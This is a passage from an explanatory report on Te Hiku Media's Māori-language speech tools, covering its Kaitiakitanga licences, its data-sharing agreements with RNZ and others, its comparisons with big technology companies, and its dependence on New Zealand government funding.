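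The companies have made some progress without Te Hiku. According to Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022), Google joined a campaign in 2017 that gathered more than 67,000 place names for a pronunciation app, then told its partners that its voice platform could not recognise te reo. In 2022 Whisper could transcribe the language, though badly, and Meta has since released a speech model that covers it too. Jones told Scoop (2024) that global companies were still behind on pronunciation and that the bigger problem was the lack of proficient speakers among the people making their tools. His assessment is two years old and may be out of date, because the field changes quickly.

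Te Hiku's own published accuracy figure has not changed much. NVIDIA put it at 92% for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes te reo with English, and in December 2025 Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025) put it at over 90%. Mixed speech looks like the area where a company could most easily overtake Te Hiku. Many Māori speakers switch between the two languages as they talk, and the companies have far more English data than Te Hiku does.

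Keegan and Eng, at the University of Waikato, recently built a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings, although the usual advice is to have hundreds. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) reports a word error rate of 6.78%. A professional evaluator rated the voice for naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness during development, and 68 fluent speakers listened to it alongside human recordings. The researchers used Piper, software that can run offline, so a community could use the voice without sending anything to a company.

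The Waikato voice shows that a company could make a product that talks with only eight hours of finished audio, which would cost US$360 at Lionbridge's rate of US$45 an hour. It doesn't show that eight hours would be enough to match Te Hiku's transcription, which is a harder problem because speech recognition has to work for everyone's voice, while text-to-speech needs only one good voice.

Companies cannot buy new recordings of the generation born before 1930, so Te Hiku's refusal is most effective at protecting the existing recordings of those speakers. But most commercial products don't need them, because a voice assistant only has to understand the people who buy it.

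## Sharing on conditions and funding the work without data sales

Te Hiku lets other people use its tools and, in a few cases, its data. It sets the terms in the Kaitiakitanga License, a family of short licences. One covers the data, and others cover the Whare Kōrero app, the transcription website Kaituhi, the pronunciation app Rongo, and the Papa Reo API, an online interface that lets other developers' software use Te Hiku's models.

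### What the licences require

Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools, and anyone who submits a recording remains the guardian of that recording. If a school submits an interview with an elder for transcription, for example, Te Hiku doesn't gain the right to train its models on it. The school can offer the interview for training if the customs that apply to the recording allow it. These terms are roughly the reverse of the Google terms that discouraged Te Hiku from using YouTube.

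Rongo, by contrast, scores a learner's pronunciation on the phone itself, and the recordings stay there unless the learner chooses to share them. If the learner does, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings, the scores and the learner's progress data. It may then use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, writes that users of the API may not use it for surveillance or tracking, to build Māori corpora, to mine Māori data, or for anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty.

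Without the ban on building corpora, a company could collect hours of Māori radio from the web, run them through the API and keep the transcripts. It would then have speech paired with text, which Te Hiku declined to give Mozilla. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* calls any attempt to build Māori data sets or language models this way a direct violation. That sentence makes no exception for Māori groups, who would presumably need permission.

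The catch-all about data sovereignty is much vaguer, and in practice Te Hiku would decide what it covers. Te Hiku also calls the licence "living" and expects to change it. A developer who builds a product on the API therefore has to trust Te Hiku not to rule the product out later. A Māori language school would probably find that easier than a company with shareholders would.

Te Hiku promises in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* to reinvest any benefit from the data in its language work. According to the Pulitzer Center, outside organisations that want the data must agree to respect Māori values, use it only as the speakers consented and pass any benefits on to Māori. Neither source gives a percentage for these benefits, so a partner would have to negotiate what counts as a fair return.

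### Who has used Te Hiku's tools and data

By April 2022 only Te Hiku had used the data licence, and the Pulitzer Center reported doubts about whether anyone could enforce it. The terms for the tools were firmer two years later, when anyone who wanted the API had to sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for the barred purposes, according to Kukutai. If a customer broke that agreement, Te Hiku could presumably sue for breach of contract without first persuading a court that guardianship of data is a legal right.

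But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so it would not have helped against OpenAI, which never asked for anything. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She thinks Māori communities themselves may be the best defence. It is unclear whether any outside company has since taken recordings under the data licence.

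In its yearly update on Papa Reo for 2021/22, Te Hiku reported working closely with university research teams and "providing access to tools and data". It did not name the teams or describe the data in that update, which is on *Data Science platform*, a page from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). The ministry funds Papa Reo.

This seems to conflict with Mahelona's statement that Te Hiku won't give its data away for research. Most likely, these researchers worked inside the project on Te Hiku's terms and did not take a copy away to use as they liked. The Papa Reo plan included academics who would supervise doctoral students, as well as Cambridge University's speech group and researchers at Oxford, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. Mozilla's machine learning group was also a partner, so Jones's refusal of its request for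 the corpus a year earlier had evidently not ended the relationship.

Te Hiku has been more willing to share with other Pacific peoples. The Pulitzer Center reports that a Cook Islands researcher used the te reo data as a base for a model of a related language and reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings. Te Hiku also worked with Afed, a Māori-led education company that was building an app for practising pronunciation. Its founder, Cam Swaison-Whaanga, who is learning te reo, said students would no longer have to feel shy about speaking in front of a class.

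These choices match the order in which Te Hiku responds to requests. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), Te Hiku Media explains that its team is too small to take up every request and gives priority to indigenous communities and people committed to supporting them. This policy doesn't exclude companies, but it gives their requests the lowest priority.

### When RNZ supplied the recordings

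In the best-documented agreement, Te Hiku receives data rather than supplying it. In September 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ announced that it would supply old radio recordings to Te Hiku, so that Te Hiku's models could learn a wider range of dialects. Ngā Taonga, the national audiovisual archive, looks after those recordings for RNZ. RNZ already had more than 60 agreements to share its content with other media, but its *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) describes this as the first for developing AI tools.

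RNZ and Te Hiku signed an initial agreement in December 2023. Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori, through an online meeting and direct conversations with people and iwi, and the three organisations settled on four conditions:

- Nobody makes money from access to the recordings.
- RNZ supplies only material that it has already broadcast and that carries no restrictions.
- Te Hiku may not rebroadcast the recordings or reuse them in any way the parties haven't agreed to.
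- The parties review the tools to see whether they handle dialects better and transcribe accurately, especially names that people no longer use.

Te Hiku thus accepted terms much like those it sets for others. The first batch came from He Rerenga Kōrero, a collection already open to the public, which a less careful developer might have downloaded without asking. Mark Bullen, who runs technology at RNZ, said Te Hiku's values and its position on data sovereignty fitted RNZ's own responsibilities for the recordings. Te Hiku's record of refusing to share data seems to have helped it here, because an archive that has to answer to the families of dead speakers has good reason to prefer such a partner.

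RNZ also planned to use the Papa Reo API in its own work, partly to make its audio easier to search. So Te Hiku provided tools in exchange for recordings, which added to its te reo data.

Te Hiku trains its models with NVIDIA's free NeMo toolkit on eight of the company's A100 processors, which Mahelona told NVIDIA were in a "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling building". The Pulitzer Center reports that Te Hiku bought its computer at half price, but does not say who gave the discount. NVIDIA gained a customer and a flattering story for its blog, but nothing in that story or the Pulitzer Center's report suggests that it received any speech data. It had no technical need for the data, because the software runs on Te Hiku's own machine.

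### Getting te reo onto every phone

Jones and Mahelona accept that they cannot reach everyone alone. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2022 that they will have to work with big technology companies if they want voice assistants on iPhones and Android phones to speak te reo. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Center that a website which reads text aloud is useful but "is not the same as making it available in everybody's hand". Jones called partnerships with these companies inevitable and said Te Hiku had written its data licence to prepare for them.

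The Rongo app has been available on Apple's phones since 2021/22, but people have to know about it and install it. Apple and Google control the built-in assistants and the keyboard's dictation button, which people use without thinking about it.

Rongo's model runs on the phone, so in principle a phone maker could include a finished te reo model without receiving the recordings used to train it. This possible compromise is speculative, since no company is known to have asked for such a model. A phone maker would probably also want to modify the model freely, and might then use it to transcribe other audio and build the corpus that the licence forbids.

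In the 2017 place-name campaign, Google could not deliver the app it had planned with Vodafone and Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission. Google had more reach than any Māori organisation could hope for, but it had no technology for the language. Jones told Waatea News that big technology companies were sometimes more interested in marketing their products than in helping indigenous people, and concluded that "we need to help ourselves".

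The other attempt went better. Stuff, the country's largest digital news site, began a pilot with Microsoft and the translation company Straker. AI translates news articles into te reo, and human translators and editors check them before publication. Microsoft's *AI strengthens te reo Māori use at NZ’s largest digital news site* explains that Stuff had raised its output from one or two te reo articles a week to one or two a day, while publishing over a hundred a day in English. Human translators alone were too slow for breaking news.

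Māori held senior positions on this project too. Grant Straker, who co-founded the translation company, belongs to Ngāti Raukawa and grew up when schools discouraged te reo. He called the project a highlight of his career. He and Carmen Parahi, who leads Stuff's work on Māori representation, thought that bringing more te reo to more readers justified working with Microsoft.

Te Hiku would probably ask who keeps the corrected translations. Each one pairs an English article with checked te reo text, ideal material for training a translation model. Microsoft did not say in its announcement who keeps them, so the arrangement may be fair or may be just what Mahelona warns about. In slides from Te Hiku Media (2022), he predicted that companies given access to Māori data would profit from it, while Māori would have "the privilege of being 'saved'".

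### Where the money comes from

Te Hiku can afford to turn companies down largely because the New Zealand government pays for its research. In 2015 a state fund for building Māori research skills paid for Mahelona, an engineer and physicist, to work at the station. Ka Hao, a government fund for Māori digital technology, supported the first speech recogniser in 2017 and 2018. Te Mātāwai, which works to revive te reo in homes and communities, paid for a prototype that assessed pronunciation. Scoop lists all three funding sources but not the amounts.

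In October 2019, MBIE awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million for Papa Reo. Dragonfly, the Wellington data science firm that had helped build the first speech tools, announced the award in *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019). The funding runs for seven years from 2020 and is part of a NZ$49 million government data science programme. Te Hiku's was the only project in the programme not run by a university.

The grant is some 600 times the US$14,000 (roughly NZ$21,000 at the time) that Te Hiku's 310-hour contest corpus would have cost at Lionbridge's lower rate. This comparison is only an illustration, because it is unclear whether the rate was for an hour of finished audio or an hour of work, and the money would have gone to the speakers, not to Te Hiku. Nobody has published a price for the whole corpus, which could be worth far more to a buyer than it cost to record, so it is impossible to say how much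 income Te Hiku has given up.

Te Hiku's filings on the Charities Register show how much the organisation grew once the grant began.

| Year to June | Income (NZ$ million) | Spending (NZ$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 2019 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 2020 | 1.99 | 1.42 |
| 2021 | 3.11 | 3.06 |
| 2022 | 4.05 | 3.10 |
| 2023 | 3.80 | 3.15 |
| 2024 | 3.52 | 3.23 |
| 2025 | 3.72 | 3.92 |

If MBIE pays the NZ$13 million in equal annual payments, it comes to about NZ$1.86 million a year, or half of Te Hiku's income in the year to June 2025. Te Hiku would receive less if some of the money goes to partners. The income totals don't separate grants from earnings, so they don't show how much Te Hiku makes from its tools and services.

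MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika Smart Ideas* records a further NZ$999,999 in public funding over two years from October 2023, for a project led by Mahelona on language tools for climate research. The station's journalism is funded separately. NZ On Air's *Significant funding injection to boost Māori journalism* lists up to NZ$460,000 for Te Hiku's regional reporting, and in October 2025 Te Māngai Pāho, the state agency for Māori broadcasting, approved up to NZ$850,000 for the station's regional news.

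### What happens when the grant ends

The Papa Reo money runs out in 2027, and MBIE has not said on its programme page what will follow. Te Hiku spent about NZ$200,000 more than it received in the year to June 2025, its first deficit in at least ten years. It had surpluses totalling about NZ$2.5 million over the previous five years, but some of that may have gone into equipment, so it may not all be available to pay a research team.

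MBIE told RNZ (2025) that it had found NZ$37.5 million from expiring contracts in the Strategic Science Investment Fund to help fund a new Institute for Advanced Technology. Papa Reo's grant comes from the same fund and is close to ending. Te Hiku could reasonably worry, but any link between this reallocation and Papa Reo's grant is an inference.

Broadcasting funding also looks tight. Te Māngai Pāho planned for the loss of NZ$16 million in 2026/27, about a quarter of its total funding. In May 2026 the government announced NZ$48 million for Māori broadcasting over four years. Spread evenly, that would be NZ$12 million a year, NZ$4 million less than the loss. Te Māngai Pāho (2026) was still waiting to hear how the government would allocate the money.

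By refusing to sell data, Te Hiku has avoided depending on technology companies and has come to depend heavily on the state. This is uncomfortable for an organisation whose case starts with what the state's schools did to te reo. But the Crown helped cause the language's decline, so paying for its recovery is closer to a debt than a favour. Te Hiku also keeps its recordings, models and computer when a grant ends, whereas selling the corpus would have brought in money once and given the buyer a permanent copy.

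The state also funded the project's promise of "the indigenisation of digital devices worldwide", which appears in a public statement that MBIE reproduces. Te Hiku has built the models, but it can't achieve this alone because other companies make the devices.

The obvious way to replace some of the grant is to charge for tools, which Te Hiku can do without selling recordings. Schools, broadcasters and government departments could pay for transcription without getting access to the data. Te Hiku reported in its 2022/23 update that its new bilingual model was at least 50% more accurate than Meta's and OpenAI's in both te reo and New Zealand English, so it has something worth paying for.

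But Te Hiku has also promised Māori developers free access, and many of the people it most wants to help have little money. The agreement with RNZ also bars anyone from making money from access to the recordings it covers. Whether Te Hiku could charge for a model trained on them depends on how strictly the parties read that condition.
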